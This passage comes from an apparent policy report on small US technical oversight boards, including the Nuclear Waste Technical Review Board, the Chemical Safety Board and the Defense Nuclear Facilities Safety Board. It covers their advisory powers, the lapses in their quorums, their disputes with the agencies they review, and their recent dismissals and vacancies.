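Five months later, WISE News Communique (1999), an antinuclear newsletter, reported that the department had proposed a cooler design. The repository would be a third larger, have a giant ventilation system and stay open for 125 years, which would add more than $1 billion to the cost. Agencies don't usually volunteer for extra costs, and the department's own contractor had recommended a hotter design, so the board's letter is a likely cause. But by 2003 the department had dropped the cooler design for one in which container surfaces would peak at around 180°C.

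By then the debate had shifted from the rock to the metal containers that would hold the waste. The department planned to give them an outer layer of Alloy 22, a nickel alloy that resists corrosion well. But dust would settle on the containers, and some salts in dust can draw moisture from the air and form brine even above the normal boiling point of water. Brine can corrode metal quickly in narrow gaps, such as those under a layer of dust.

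In an October 21, 2003 letter, all ten members warned that this was likely to happen during roughly the first thousand years of the repository. The evidence came from the department's own laboratory and from a research center working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which would license the site. In tests with calcium chloride brine, corrosion began at about 140°C. The members concluded that the hot design "will result in perforation of the waste packages", with a possible release of radioactive material. They thought perforation was unlikely below 95°C.

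Margaret Chu, who ran the waste program, replied within six days. According to the Las Vegas Sun, she was "deeply disappointed" that the letter had come out early, and argued that its conclusions depended on extreme and unlikely conditions. Joe Egan, Nevada's lawyer on Yucca Mountain, said the department was "running scared". The board supported its position with a technical report in November.

The department then did new work on the dust and found that it was unlikely to hold much calcium chloride. It presented this work at a public board meeting in May 2004. In a letter of July 28, 2004, the board withdrew its main warning and called this kind of corrosion unlikely during the hottest period. It added that the department's contractors had spent several years testing metal in brines that the mountain's chemistry ruled out, because corrosion scientists and geochemists hadn't been working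 together closely enough.

This is the best-documented case of the board changing what the department did. The board thanked Chu for responding to its letters and report, and the new analyses addressed the point in dispute. However, the department kept the hot design, and the board's members had been too confident in October. The episode produced a better answer to an important safety question and exposed years of poorly aimed testing, though it would count as a failure if judged by the number of recommendations adopted.

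The question reopened when the department found that mixtures of nitrate and chloride salts, which the dust would probably contain, could form brine at 200°C or more. The department argued that nitrates would protect the metal, and left this kind of corrosion out of the computer model it used to estimate the repository's long-term safety, although the model included corrosion from water dripping into the tunnels. After a two-day workshop failed to settle the matter, board chair B. John Garrick told the department in January 2007 that he found the different treatment "puzzling". The board accepted the department's step-by-step method for ruling out this corrosion, but not the evidence for some of the steps.

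That July the board asked for more. Dust from the cooling phase of the big heater test suggested that the protective nitrate might disappear over time. The board had pressed for that test in the early 1990s, and its results now raised doubts about the department's safety case. The department filed its license application the following year, and the board had no power to delay it.

### The end of Yucca Mountain

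Rampal's (2026) policy brief on nuclear waste reports that the department applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2008 for permission to build the repository and tried to withdraw the application two years later. The department cited decisions by Congress and the president to look for alternatives through a Blue Ribbon Commission. By then the government had spent 25 years and $15 billion on the project, according to AllGov's *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board*.

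Political opposition, rather than anything the board had written about heat, water or metal, caused this. Nevada's politicians had fought the site for two decades, and one of them, Harry Reid, was now majority leader of the Senate. President Obama had campaigned against the project. The board's job was to judge whether the department's science was valid, and no review could have made Nevada accept the waste.

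The board survived because its mandate covers all the department's work under the waste law, not only Yucca Mountain. It moved on to reviewing research into other kinds of rock, as well as storage and transport. The country still has no repository. *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites in the United States* (Larson, 2026) lists 80 sites holding spent fuel, 26 of them with no working reactor. The government has paid $12.2 billion in court judgments over the delay.

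### The March 2025 letter

On March 18, 2025, the board summed up its views for a new Congress and a new energy secretary, Chris Wright, in one finding, two conclusions and a recommendation. *Board Letter to U.S. Congress and Secretary to Energy* (Kearney, 2025) reproduces the text.

The board found that the country needs at least one deep repository. It concluded that, as of December 2024, the Department of Energy had no effective program that could lead to one. The board praised much of the department's research but pointed out that studying hypothetical sites can't replace studying a real one. It also concluded that plans for temporary storage will probably run into trouble, because communities are less likely to accept waste if they doubt it will ever leave. It recommended that the department work with Congress on a way to choose, license, build and run a repository.

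The members wrote that none of this "should come as a surprise to anyone". In keeping with the statute, they also declined to recommend any policy. So the board could tell Congress that the program was stuck, but not how to persuade a state to take the waste, which no one had yet managed to do.

### The 2025 dismissals

The members who contributed to that letter didn't know whether they still had jobs. On January 21, 2025 the White House personnel office had emailed every member except the chair, Peter Swift, asking them to resign within two days or lose their positions. One member ignored the request and heard nothing more, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Independent nuclear waste board members asked to resign* (2025). In late March the board was still waiting for the White House to explain. Swift regarded the email as part of a general effort to shrink the government, not a sign of indifference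 to nuclear waste, Camacho and Doyle (2025) reported in *Trump dismantled the nuclear waste oversight panel. Now what?*

On July 16, the White House dismissed seven members. Two others who had received the January email had already left: Ronald Ballinger and Lake Barrett, the former official who had received the board's 1999 letter on repository design. Swift was now the only member. A board spokesman said the staff and funding remained in place, according to *Trump axes nuclear waste oversight panel* (Camacho, 2025).

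The board slowed down at first. It sent Congress a report on its past activities in September 2025, but postponed a public meeting planned for August and then its replacement in November. Its executive director retired at the end of the year. The board's activity picked up again in 2026. It published a new strategic plan in April and held a public meeting in June, where speakers from countries including Finland and Germany described their countries' repository programs.

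Swift then wrote to the department on July 24 about the Trump administration's invitation to states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would store and perhaps recycle spent fuel. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still needs 'one to two' repositories for spent nuclear fuel* (2026) reports that he said the campuses wouldn't remove the need for a repository, since almost all existing spent fuel has no plausible route to reuse. He also warned that the department was concentrating on finding sites and neglecting the organization it would need to develop them. Another letter, on storage and transport, followed on August 21.

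These letters present their views as the board's, although the board had only one member. PCLOB's staff had to attach a label to theirs. The July letter is partly defensible because it mostly repeats the finding that ten members had helped to write in March 2025. Swift will find new technical questions harder. He is a geoscientist, and in 2003 the board had members who could argue with the department about the chemistry of crevice corrosion. He can hire consultants, but they don't have a member's standing to disagree with him in public.

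Unlike Beth Williams at PCLOB, Swift has no fixed departure date, because the holdover rule lets him stay until a successor arrives. If the president dismissed him too, the staff would have no one with the authority to issue advice.

### Who has to listen

For a small sum, the board repeatedly gave the department expert criticism that it couldn't easily dismiss as political. The narrow remit helped. The members could embarrass the department in October 2003 and clear it nine months later because they were answering a technical question about dust. The Academy's role also helped by stopping a president from packing the board with loyalists, though a president can still empty the board or leave it empty.

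The nomination rule doesn't ensure that members are independent of the people they review, either. The statute excludes the department's current employees but not former ones. Barrett had run the waste program. Swift had led work on the Yucca Mountain safety model, which the board criticized in 2007, and was chief scientist of the program's lead laboratory when the department applied for its license. In a specialized field, the best-qualified reviewers have often worked for the organization under review, and AI testers who come from the big labs are in much the same position.

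The department's willingness to answer is harder to copy. Chu replied in writing to several of the board's 2003 letters, usually after about three months, though no law required it. She had good reason to reply, because the department needed a license from a regulator with binding power, and Nevada's lawyers were ready to use any criticism it left unanswered. Much of the board's influence came from that coming legal contest, and the department could ignore its letters much more easily after giving up on the license.

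States may become a new audience for the board's advice. *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House wants Congress to let the department make deals with willing states, and the administration has signed memoranda with five. These efforts stem more from the president's wish to quadruple nuclear power than from the board's letters. But a state deciding whether to accept waste for a few decades has a strong interest in knowing whether the waste will ever leave, and the board has already given its opinion on that.

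## The Chemical Safety Board

The Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions, fires and toxic leaks at industrial plants and recommends ways to prevent them. PCLOB and the NWTRB review government agencies, but the Chemical Safety Board mostly examines private companies. It can enter their sites and demand their records, but it can't fine them or order them to change anything. Since it opened in January 1998, it has issued more than a thousand recommendations, and the recipients have acted on most of them. The terms of its two remaining members end in February 2027, and the law doesn't let them stay on until they are replaced.

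### The right to investigate

Congress created the board in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act and modeled it on the transport board covered in the next section. The president appoints five members, the Senate confirms them, and they serve five-year terms. The statute, reproduced in the Chemical Safety Board's *Legislative Authority*, requires expertise in fields such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering or toxicology. It does not limit how many members can belong to one party. Members can be dismissed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

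The board's job is to establish the cause of any accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial damage. There are far more of these accidents than its staff of 42 can cover, and investigators have gone to only about 180 in 28 years. They may enter the site, inspect equipment and records, and take samples. The board can also subpoena witnesses and documents itself, whereas PCLOB has to ask the Attorney General to issue a subpoena.

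The board can send recommendations to anyone, including companies, trade associations, unions and state governments. Most recipients don't have to respond, but the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Secretary of Labor must reply in writing within 180 days, say whether a new rule will follow, and give reasons for any refusal. The Secretary's department includes the workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

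Congress deliberately kept the board separate from these regulators. AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, quotes the Senate's reasoning in *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025). The Senate argued that regulators are slow to admit that their rules were inadequate, and that their investigators tend to look for violations and miss other causes. Congress also barred the use of the board's conclusions as evidence in damages suits, which gives companies one less reason to resist an investigation.

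The law also bars agencies from requiring the board to get approval for its reports, testimony or budget requests before sending them to Congress. Under the same rule, the White House would have had no right to make its 200 edits to PCLOB's 2007 report.

### Five deaths at a corn mill

On the night of May 31, 2017, corn dust exploded at Didion Milling's plant in Cambria, Wisconsin. Five of the nineteen people working there died, and the other fourteen were injured.

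OSHA proposed about $1.8 million in fines that November. Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges, and in the fall of 2023 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $10.25 million in restitution. The Chemical Safety Board published its report in December 2023, six and a half years after the explosion, with nine recommendations to the company.

For the next twenty months, the board saw no action from Didion. In August 2025 it publicly criticized the company, which quickly prompted a response. Coyle (2025), in *CSB Updated the Status of 15 Incident Recommendations*, reported that by early September the board had marked all nine responses acceptable, because Didion had described what it had done or would do and promised to finish by the end of the month. At that stage, "acceptable" meant only that the company had a plan. Two weeks later the board closed four of the nine, and none of the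 Didion recommendations listed on its *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* page is still open.

The public criticism got an answer from Didion, which had no duty to give one, but it is less clear how much safer the criticism made the mill. Didion told the board that it had already made some of the changes, and after the fines and the guilty plea it had strong reasons to make them anyway. The method doesn't always work, either. That same September, Chemical Facility Security News (2025) reported that Yenkin-Majestic, a paint company with five recommendations outstanding, had never responded despite repeated attempts by the board's staff.

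The board's greatest influence has probably come through industry standards. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Most of the dead were in or near temporary trailers close to the unit that blew up. That October, long before it finished its investigation, the board urged the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association whose standards refineries widely follow, to write guidance on where to put such trailers. The institute published it in 2007. It didn't have to reply to the board, but its members wanted to avoid another accident like the one at Texas City.

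Regulators do owe a reply, and they have often been slower to act. Three chemical disasters in 2019 grew worse because workers couldn't shut off the flow of fuel or chemicals from a safe distance. The board asked EPA and OSHA to act on remote shutoffs, and according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026), both recommendations were still open more than two years later. The agencies may still have met the 180-day deadline for replying, since an agency can agree to a recommendation and then take years to write a rule.

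### What "closed" means

In November 2026 the Chemical Safety Board counted 1,061 recommendations, of which 932 (88%) were closed and 129 open. The closure rate is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of closure cover cases in which the recipient did nothing. The board's *What are CSB recommendations?* page lists these kinds, although it also explains that a recommendation closes when the recipient has shown evidence of appropriate action.

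An archived copy of the board's *Recommendations Statistics* page gives the breakdown for January 2017, when it had closed 599 of 788.

| How the recommendation closed | Number | Share of closed |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient did what the board asked | 501 | 84% |
| Recipient did more than the board asked | 14 | 2% |
| Recipient met the goal another way | 8 | 1% |
| Recipient refused or never answered, and the board gave up | 23 | 4% |
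| Recommendation no longer applied, for example because the plant had closed | 44 | 7% |
| Board accepted the objection or replaced the recommendation | 9 | 2% |

Of the recommendations the board had closed, 87% had led to action, which was 66% of all those it had issued. If closed recommendations still lead to action at the same rate, about three-quarters of all recommendations would have done so by now. That is still a very good record for a body that can't make anyone comply.

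However, the board itself decides whether its recommendations have been met. Staff assess each response and the members vote on the status. They seem patient more than lenient. The board's voting records show that in April 2024 it closed a recommendation to the American Petroleum Institute from a 2001 acid tank explosion in Delaware. In March 2026 it closed one to California's governor and legislature about a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026). A yearly closure rate therefore mostly reflects recommendations from earlier years. The board closed 51 recommendations and issued 25 in fiscal 2025, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026), so the rate would have risen even if every recipient had ignored the new ones.

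### The rule it took a court to get

The board can make only one kind of rule that binds companies. The 1990 law directed it to issue a regulation requiring companies to report accidental releases. Without that regulation, the board depended on news reports and on notices that companies sent to other agencies.

The Chemical Safety Board took more than twenty years after opening to issue its accident-reporting rule. In 2009 it published an early notice asking for comments, then took no further action. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a nonprofit that represents government whistleblowers, sued the board along with other groups. The board argued that it had few resources and could learn about accidents in other ways. In February 2019 a federal judge in Washington rejected these arguments and gave the board twelve months to issue a rule. The rule came out in February 2020. Companies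 must now report within eight hours any release that causes a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in damage.

The board's excuse about resources was weak, because the law lets a report to the National Response Center, the government's existing hotline for spills, count as a report to the board, and it leaves enforcement to EPA. The board's job was mostly drafting. More likely, the members saw the board as an investigator and didn't want to start policing the companies whose help it needed. The board still stresses that it isn't a regulator, and in November 2025 it amended its regulations, in *Internal Governance*, to add the word "nonregulatory" to its description.

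The episode suggests that small bodies do not always want more power than they have. Congress had given the board a legal right to learn about every serious accident, but outsiders had to force the board to use it. The board has since begun publishing summaries of the accidents that companies report.

### Quarrels and empty seats

The board has not had five members since 2011, and it has also had some bitter internal fights. These two problems did different kinds of damage, though critics often treat them as one.

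The worst infighting on the board came in 2015. In January the members met in Richmond, California, to vote on the report about the Chevron fire. The chair, Rafael Moure-Eraso, and one colleague also voted there to shift power to the chair and drop three unfinished investigations, over the objection of the third member, Mark Griffon. Moure-Eraso resigned two months later under pressure from Congress.

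The trouble continued. POGO, a watchdog group, wrote that the board's general counsel had told Griffon he would ask the Justice Department about the dispute over who ran the agency. A few days later another member, Rick Engler, put the general counsel and the managing director on leave. POGO called the board "an agency in crisis". In June the members passed a rule limiting the chair's power. *Organization and Functions of the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board* (2015) required the chair to bring any vote that a member wanted to debate before a public meeting within 90 days, and to hold at least four such meetings a year.

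Smaller problems came to light in 2018, when inspectors learned that a member had publicized budget figures before Congress saw them and had commented on a proposed rule before the board had a position. The EPA Office of Inspector General, which also audits this board, traced the problem to the statute in its *Fiscal Year 2019 U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Management Challenges* (2019). The statute gives the chair no authority over the other members, and the office suggested that the board ask Congress to change this. The removal protection that makes members hard for a president to dismiss also makes them hard for a chair to manage.

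The same audit warned about vacancies. The terms of the three remaining members would all run out by August 2020, and the Senate had taken an average of 10.5 months to confirm them after nomination. The Senate confirmed one new member, Katherine Lemos, in March 2020. The last of the old members left on May 1, and Lemos ran the board alone until February 2022. The regulations didn't make clear whether one person could be a quorum. Lemos told a meeting that September that there was "no question" about it, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board moving forward with 'quorum of one,' adds staff*, and she went on approving investigation reports by herself.

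By then the board had a backlog of unfinished investigations that eventually reached 17, some of them from 2016. Lemos resigned in July 2022, saying that she had lost confidence in the board's priorities. Steve Owens, one of two members who had joined that February, took over as chair. The board finished the last case in the backlog in December 2023, the month of the Didion report. Over three years it published 22 investigation reports, more than in any previous three-year period.

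The empty seats don't explain the backlog well, because it began when the board had four members. Lemos could approve reports on her own, so a missing quorum wasn't holding them up. The two members left after she resigned had started to clear the backlog before a third, Catherine Sandoval, joined in February 2023. The inspector general's 2022 review, which SEJ (2022) summarizes, pointed to other causes. The board was slow to replace investigators and senior staff, had no plans for handing over their cases, and used outdated procedures for writing reports. It also had more money by the time it caught up, with its budget rising from $12 million in 2021 to $14.4 million in 2023. The board credits its current leadership, which may be right, but that leadership has an interest in the explanation.

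The vacancies did cause harm. They left Lemos with no colleague to question her decisions, and PEER complained that staff were doing management work instead of investigating. Mostly, though, the vacancies seem to have slowed the board down, while the quarrels of 2015 left three investigations unfinished. The inspector general identified another cause of the board's problems in 2018, when the president's repeated proposals to abolish the agency made it hard to hire and keep staff.

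### Six attempts to close the board

President Trump has proposed ending the board's funding in all six budgets of his two terms so far. The fiscal 2026 proposal would have paid for the closure from an $844,145 emergency fund meant for unexpectedly expensive investigations.

The main argument against the board is that it duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA, which also investigate chemical accidents. The White House wants agencies that can issue regulations to do this work. Safety+Health's *Trump administration wants to cut OSHA and MSHA budgets* quotes the White House's complaint that the board "generates unprompted studies" and proposes rules it has no authority to make. The Clinton administration took a similar approach in the mid-1990s, when it left the new board without money and looked to EPA and OSHA to do its work, until Congress funded the board.

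The investigations overlap somewhat. At Didion, OSHA and the prosecutors had both finished before the board published anything. But the complaint describes what the law asks for. The statute authorizes the board to study hazards "whether or not an accidental release has occurred", and to propose rules to the regulators. The board's investigations also tend to produce different results from OSHA's. After a fatal refinery fire in Ohio in 2022, OSHA proposed about $156,000 in penalties for breaking existing rules, and the board recommended that refineries adopt policies for handling overflows. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* (2025), Courtney Malveaux, a lawyer for employers, called agencies like the board "the brains" and OSHA "the brawn".

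The administration has also raised a constitutional objection, telling Oregon Public Broadcasting on June 1, 2026, that the board was an "unconstitutional independent agency" that interferes with the president's control of the executive branch (Sherwood, 2026, *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*). The section on legal force covers this argument.

Congress has continued to fund the board. It provided $14 million for fiscal 2026, only $400,000 less than the year before, and Trump signed the bill in January 2026, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026). Support has come from both parties. In 2018 Republican committee chairs in the House and Senate wrote to the White House asking it to fill the board's empty seats. Support may be weakening, though. For fiscal 2027 some Republicans in Congress proposed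 keeping the board open but cutting its funding by more than 40%.

The board's most useful ally is the industry it investigates. The American Chemistry Council represents chemical makers, including 3M and ExxonMobil. In 2020 its spokesman told Reuters that it wanted every board seat filled and the board adequately funded, and that it had made this case to Congress but not to the White House (Seba, 2020, *Gutted Chemical Safety Board Tries to Proceed with Single Board Member*). By 2025 it was lobbying both. The United Steelworkers, whose members work in many of the same plants, also defended the board.

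Companies have good reasons to like an investigator that can't fine them. They learn from competitors' accidents at no cost, and the board's conclusions can't be used against them in a damages suit. German interest groups gave a similar reason for wanting their country's AI safety institute to stay separate from regulators. The record doesn't suggest that industry has captured the board, which still names companies that ignore it and regularly asks regulators for stricter rules. The board has probably survived because it lacks binding power, but that is also why a recommendation can stay open for twenty years.

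Outside support has mattered more than the board's legal protection. The law lets it send Congress a budget request without any agency's approval. But its request for fiscal 2026 asked for nothing and, as The Spokesman-Review noted, described the board's work as duplicating that of EPA and OSHA. The wording, which calls the board "they", matches the White House's. The *Budget Request FY 2027* repeats the president's figure of $0. Owens, meanwhile, told the public in a video that the board "more than pays for itself". The members evidently decided to make their case elsewhere rather than fight over the official document.

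### The letter to EPA

In 2026 EPA was planning to weaken accident-prevention rules that the Biden administration had introduced for thousands of industrial sites. The board's only two members, Owens and Sylvia Johnson, openly opposed the plan, writing to the agency in May that it would be "a significant step backwards". According to SEJ's *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy* (2026), they asked EPA to keep mandatory audits at plants that had already had accidents, measures to encourage safer chemicals, protection against storms and floods, and a rule letting workers stop a job they think is unsafe.

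An EPA spokeswoman said the agency welcomed the board's input. The letter is more notable for its senders, two Biden nominees at an agency the president wanted to close, who criticized his administration while Congress was deciding their budget. PCLOB's remaining member has done nothing comparable. The president didn't empty the board in response. In September it published a final report on an explosion at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania (WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell Polymers Monaca* (2026)), which requires two votes under the board's rules.

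### Two votes, until February

Congress never set a quorum for the Chemical Safety Board, so the members wrote their own rule, which requires three members, or everyone in office if there are fewer than three. After Sandoval left in July 2025, Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board again without a quorum but pledges more 'terrific work'* reported that the board had lost its quorum, but under this rule the two remaining members, Owens and Johnson, could still form one. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) explains that the two now have to agree on every decision, because a tie means no action.

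If only one member is left, that person has much narrower powers than Lemos had. The limits come from the board's own orders, mainly *Board Order 028* (2025).

| A lone member may | A lone member may not |
|---|---|
| Approve the budget | Approve an investigation report |
| Approve a general safety study | Issue a new safety recommendation |
| Change the status of an old recommendation | Change any of the board's rules or orders |
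| Comment on other agencies' rules | Lay off staff or reorganize the agency |
| Speak for the board to Congress and the press | Appoint or dismiss senior officials whom the full board approved |

The members had already barred a lone member from most decisions in an order dated January 3, 2025, less than three weeks before Trump returned to office. They revised the details that July, shortly before Sandoval left. The ban on layoffs suggests that they were thinking about a future member who might want to dismantle the agency. The years under Lemos would have been reason enough for the other limits. A lone member can't undo them, because changing the rules takes a majority vote of at least two members.

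PCLOB lets its last remaining member approve staff reports, and the NWTRB's last remaining member writes letters in the board's name. The Chemical Safety Board has chosen not to publish accident findings when it has only one member. This protects its reputation better, because readers know that at least two people voted for any investigation report, but it also means that one resignation would stop the board's main work.

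The board could soon have no members. Johnson took office on February 3, 2022, for five years, and the inspector general lists her term as the first to expire. Owens's term also ends in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*. The statute has no rule letting members stay on after their terms end, and the 2019 audit treated the end of a term as the day a member leaves. So Owens may serve alone briefly, and after that the board will be empty unless the Senate has confirmed someone. PCLOB's last member has to leave by January 29, so the two boards could run out of members within weeks of each other. Congress has repeatedly saved the Chemical Safety Board's budget, but it can't nominate members, and by late spring Trump had made no move to fill the three empty seats.

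On May 26, 2026, a tank holding 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid burst at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The board sent a team. Its investigations usually take six to eighteen months, so the staff may well finish this one after February. They could still collect evidence and draft findings, but by then no one could approve the report.

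## The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the National Transportation Safety Board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot order anyone to adopt their recommendations, but a cabinet secretary has to answer them in writing. By the NTSB's own count, recipients have acted on a little over 80% of the more than 15,000 recommendations it has issued since 1967. The DNFSB, by contrast, is down to one member and can no longer issue formal recommendations, and the Department of Energy has left many of its requests unanswered.

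### Two duties to respond

Congress created the DNFSB in 1988, after decades in which the government kept outside safety reviewers away from its nuclear weapons plants. The board covers about 100 facilities at ten sites, where Energy Department contractors make plutonium parts, take weapons apart and handle radioactive waste. No more than three of its five members can belong to the same party. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the board had about 110 staff, some of whom work permanently at five of the sites.

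When the board makes a formal recommendation, the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out what happens next:

1. The board sends the Secretary of Energy a draft, and the Secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board publishes the final version in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the public has 30 days to comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, or 90 if the board agrees, the Secretary must publish a reply that accepts or rejects the recommendation, in whole or in part.
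4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board must reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to six congressional committees.
5. If the Secretary accepts, the board must receive a plan within 90 days. The department then has a year to carry it out, or must tell the committees why it needs longer.

The Secretary can also report to the president and the committees that a recommendation is unaffordable or would interfere with meeting weapons requirements. If the board sees an imminent or severe threat to the public, the president decides instead. The procedure has no penalty for a Secretary who misses a deadline.

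The NTSB's procedure is shorter. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of a recommendation. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department will adopt and reasons for anything it won't, and the board makes both the recommendation and the reply public. If the department refuses, the procedure has no further step, though the board can record the response as unacceptable and keep asking. The board also sends many recommendations to airlines, railroads and state governments, which don't have to reply.

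On paper, then, the DNFSB has the stronger tool.

### Recommendation 2020-1

In 2020 the DNFSB recommended that the Department of Energy strengthen its own nuclear safety requirements. The department accepted at least part of the recommendation and promised in its implementation plan to issue a new nuclear safety order by December 27, 2024. In December 2024 it moved the deadline to March 31, 2025. In August 2025 the board's acting chairman, Thomas Summers, listed the order among the department's overdue items. The board asked again about the work promised under the recommendation in an April 2026 letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright (DNFSB, 2026), and it was still asking in July.

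The department rewrote its safety rules in 2026, but not in the way the board had wanted. By spring it had stopped using its normal review system for draft directives, which had let its own safety experts and the board comment on them. On August 13 it announced "Project Velocity", which revised 46 directives and cancelled four others, according to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The department describes this as a move from checking procedures to judging results. New Mexico legislators objected that some of the deleted requirements dated from accidents in their state, including a 2014 leak at an underground waste site that exposed 21 workers to low doses of radiation (nuclear-news, *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls*, 2026).

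The department had rejected an earlier recommendation, made in 2019, about a plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The board warned that an accident there, such as a fire after an earthquake, could give nearby workers a large dose of radiation. After the rejection, the board asked for a yearly report on the department's progress in upgrading the plant's safety systems, so some work was evidently under way. The report due in April 2026 never arrived. In these two cases, the department's formal response did not reliably predict what it then did.

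### The 2018 order

In 2018 the Department of Energy issued Order 140.1, claiming that it, rather than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, decides what the board needs to see. The order also denied the board access to drafts and internal deliberations.

Congress responded in December 2019 by rewriting the access law. It replaced the board's "ready access" to facilities, staff and information with "prompt and unfettered access", whatever hazard rating the department has given a building. The Secretary can now refuse someone access only if they lack the right security clearance or don't need the access for their duties. Congress also confirmed that the board may see internal deliberations, by requiring it to keep them confidential, and told the board to send Congress a report twice a year listing every denial.

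GAO found in 2020 that the order was an improper attempt to take over a judgment that belonged to the board. The department replaced it, and in February 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on access, as Congress had required. The repair took nearly four years. It depended on lawmakers who cared enough to amend a statute, and the board could do little itself beyond complaining to them.

### Losing the quorum

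The 2019 law also limited members' ability to stay past the end of their terms, which later hurt the board. Previously, they could stay until a successor arrived. Congress wanted turnover because two reviews in 2018 had traced many of the agency's problems to bitter relations among its members. Since late 2020, a member whose term is over can stay only if leaving would leave the board without its quorum of three. Counsel Stack's *Establishment* records this change and a new limit on reappointment, under which a member can serve a second term only if the Senate confirmed them more than two years into the first.

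The change did what Congress intended. All the members from 2018 have left, and a staff survey score rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 by 2024. But the holdover rule lets a member stay past the end of a term only to preserve an existing quorum. When chair Joyce Connery retired in January 2025, only Summers and Patricia Lee remained, too few for a quorum, so Summers had to leave when his term ended on October 18, 2025. Lee can stay until October 2027 but can't serve a second term, because she joined just under two years into her first.

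In 2022 Congress let the board keep most of its powers for a year after losing its quorum. The board used this provision during an earlier lapse, from October 2023 to July 2024, and issued its most recent recommendation in January 2024. That recommendation concerned trucks carrying radioactive material around Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the safety plan had not considered accidents such as a vehicle going off a cliff. The board's second one-year period ended at the end of January 2026. Since then, as GAO had warned, the board has been able to offer only advice that the Secretary has no duty to answer.

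Summers prepared for this before leaving. In an October 2025 letter, DNFSB (2025) told the department that he would delegate some of his powers, including the power to issue "reporting requirements", which are demands for a written report or briefing by a set date. The board uses these much more often than formal recommendations. Ten of the 20 letters it sent on safety problems in fiscal 2024 contained a reporting requirement. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that the delegated powers went to senior staff, so they don't depend on Lee.

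Summers told the Weapons Complex Monitor that he saw strong signs of White House support. The White House and the House of Representatives both wanted to raise the board's budget for fiscal 2026, from $42 million to $45 million in the House's version. But in the fall of 2026 the White House still hadn't nominated enough members for a quorum, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026).

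### Access denied again

On January 6, 2026, the board reported to Congress that the Secretary of Energy had not formally denied it anything, although replies were slow (DNFSB, 2026). By the end of that month, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons sites, had shut the board's staff out of a regular safety call with those sites and stopped sending them reports from the Nevada test site. In February and March, it cut off their access to databases, meetings and a weekly report from the Y-12 plant in Tennessee.

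The timing matches the end of the board's one-year grace period. That may be a coincidence, but some department officials did cite the missing quorum as their reason for not replying to certain requests. The board answered that the duty to cooperate doesn't depend on a quorum. The law is slightly ambiguous, since it promises access to whatever "the Board considers necessary", and a board without a quorum can't vote on what it considers necessary. Summers's delegation was meant to solve that problem.

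On March 10, two senior officials sent field offices a memo instructing them to check with headquarters before granting any board request that might fall outside the board's authority, and not to share draft safety standards with the board at all. The department argues that the board is an advisory body, that some buildings at these sites are neither nuclear nor military, and that board staff sometimes asked for more than the law allows. The officials also noted in the memo that the board's functions exclude the safety of atomic weapons.

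The department is right that the board has limits, but most of the memo conflicts with the 2019 law. Congress had already settled the question of drafts in response to the same argument. The memo also mentions only the exclusion in the rule on weapons and leaves out the next sentence, which gives the board any information on atomic weapons that it needs for its work.

On July 10, DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit denials to Congress and called its access problems the most serious in its history. It counted many overdue answers as denials too. Two of the cases concern the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons:

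- NNSA paused its help with a review of the electrical testers there, which could be dangerous if they sent stray current into a nuclear explosive. It wanted to consider whether the subject was within the board's jurisdiction, and the board couldn't do the review.
- NNSA exempted two projects there permanently from basic nuclear safety rules, and refused to show the board the expert reviews behind that decision because they were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

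The Secretary had not answered the April letter either. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Nevada site was still restricting the board. Members of Congress have written letters about the new safety rules, and a committee of New Mexico's legislature voted unanimously to ask President Trump to restore the board's access and fill its seats. Congress changed the law in 2019, but this time the law already contains the provisions the board needs.

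### How the transport board works

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and the most serious accidents on railroads, roads, waterways and pipelines. It has about 400 staff and received $140 million in fiscal 2024, more than three times the DNFSB's budget. Its five members have the same removal protection as members of the Chemical Safety Board. They can stay after their terms end until a successor arrives, as DNFSB members once could.

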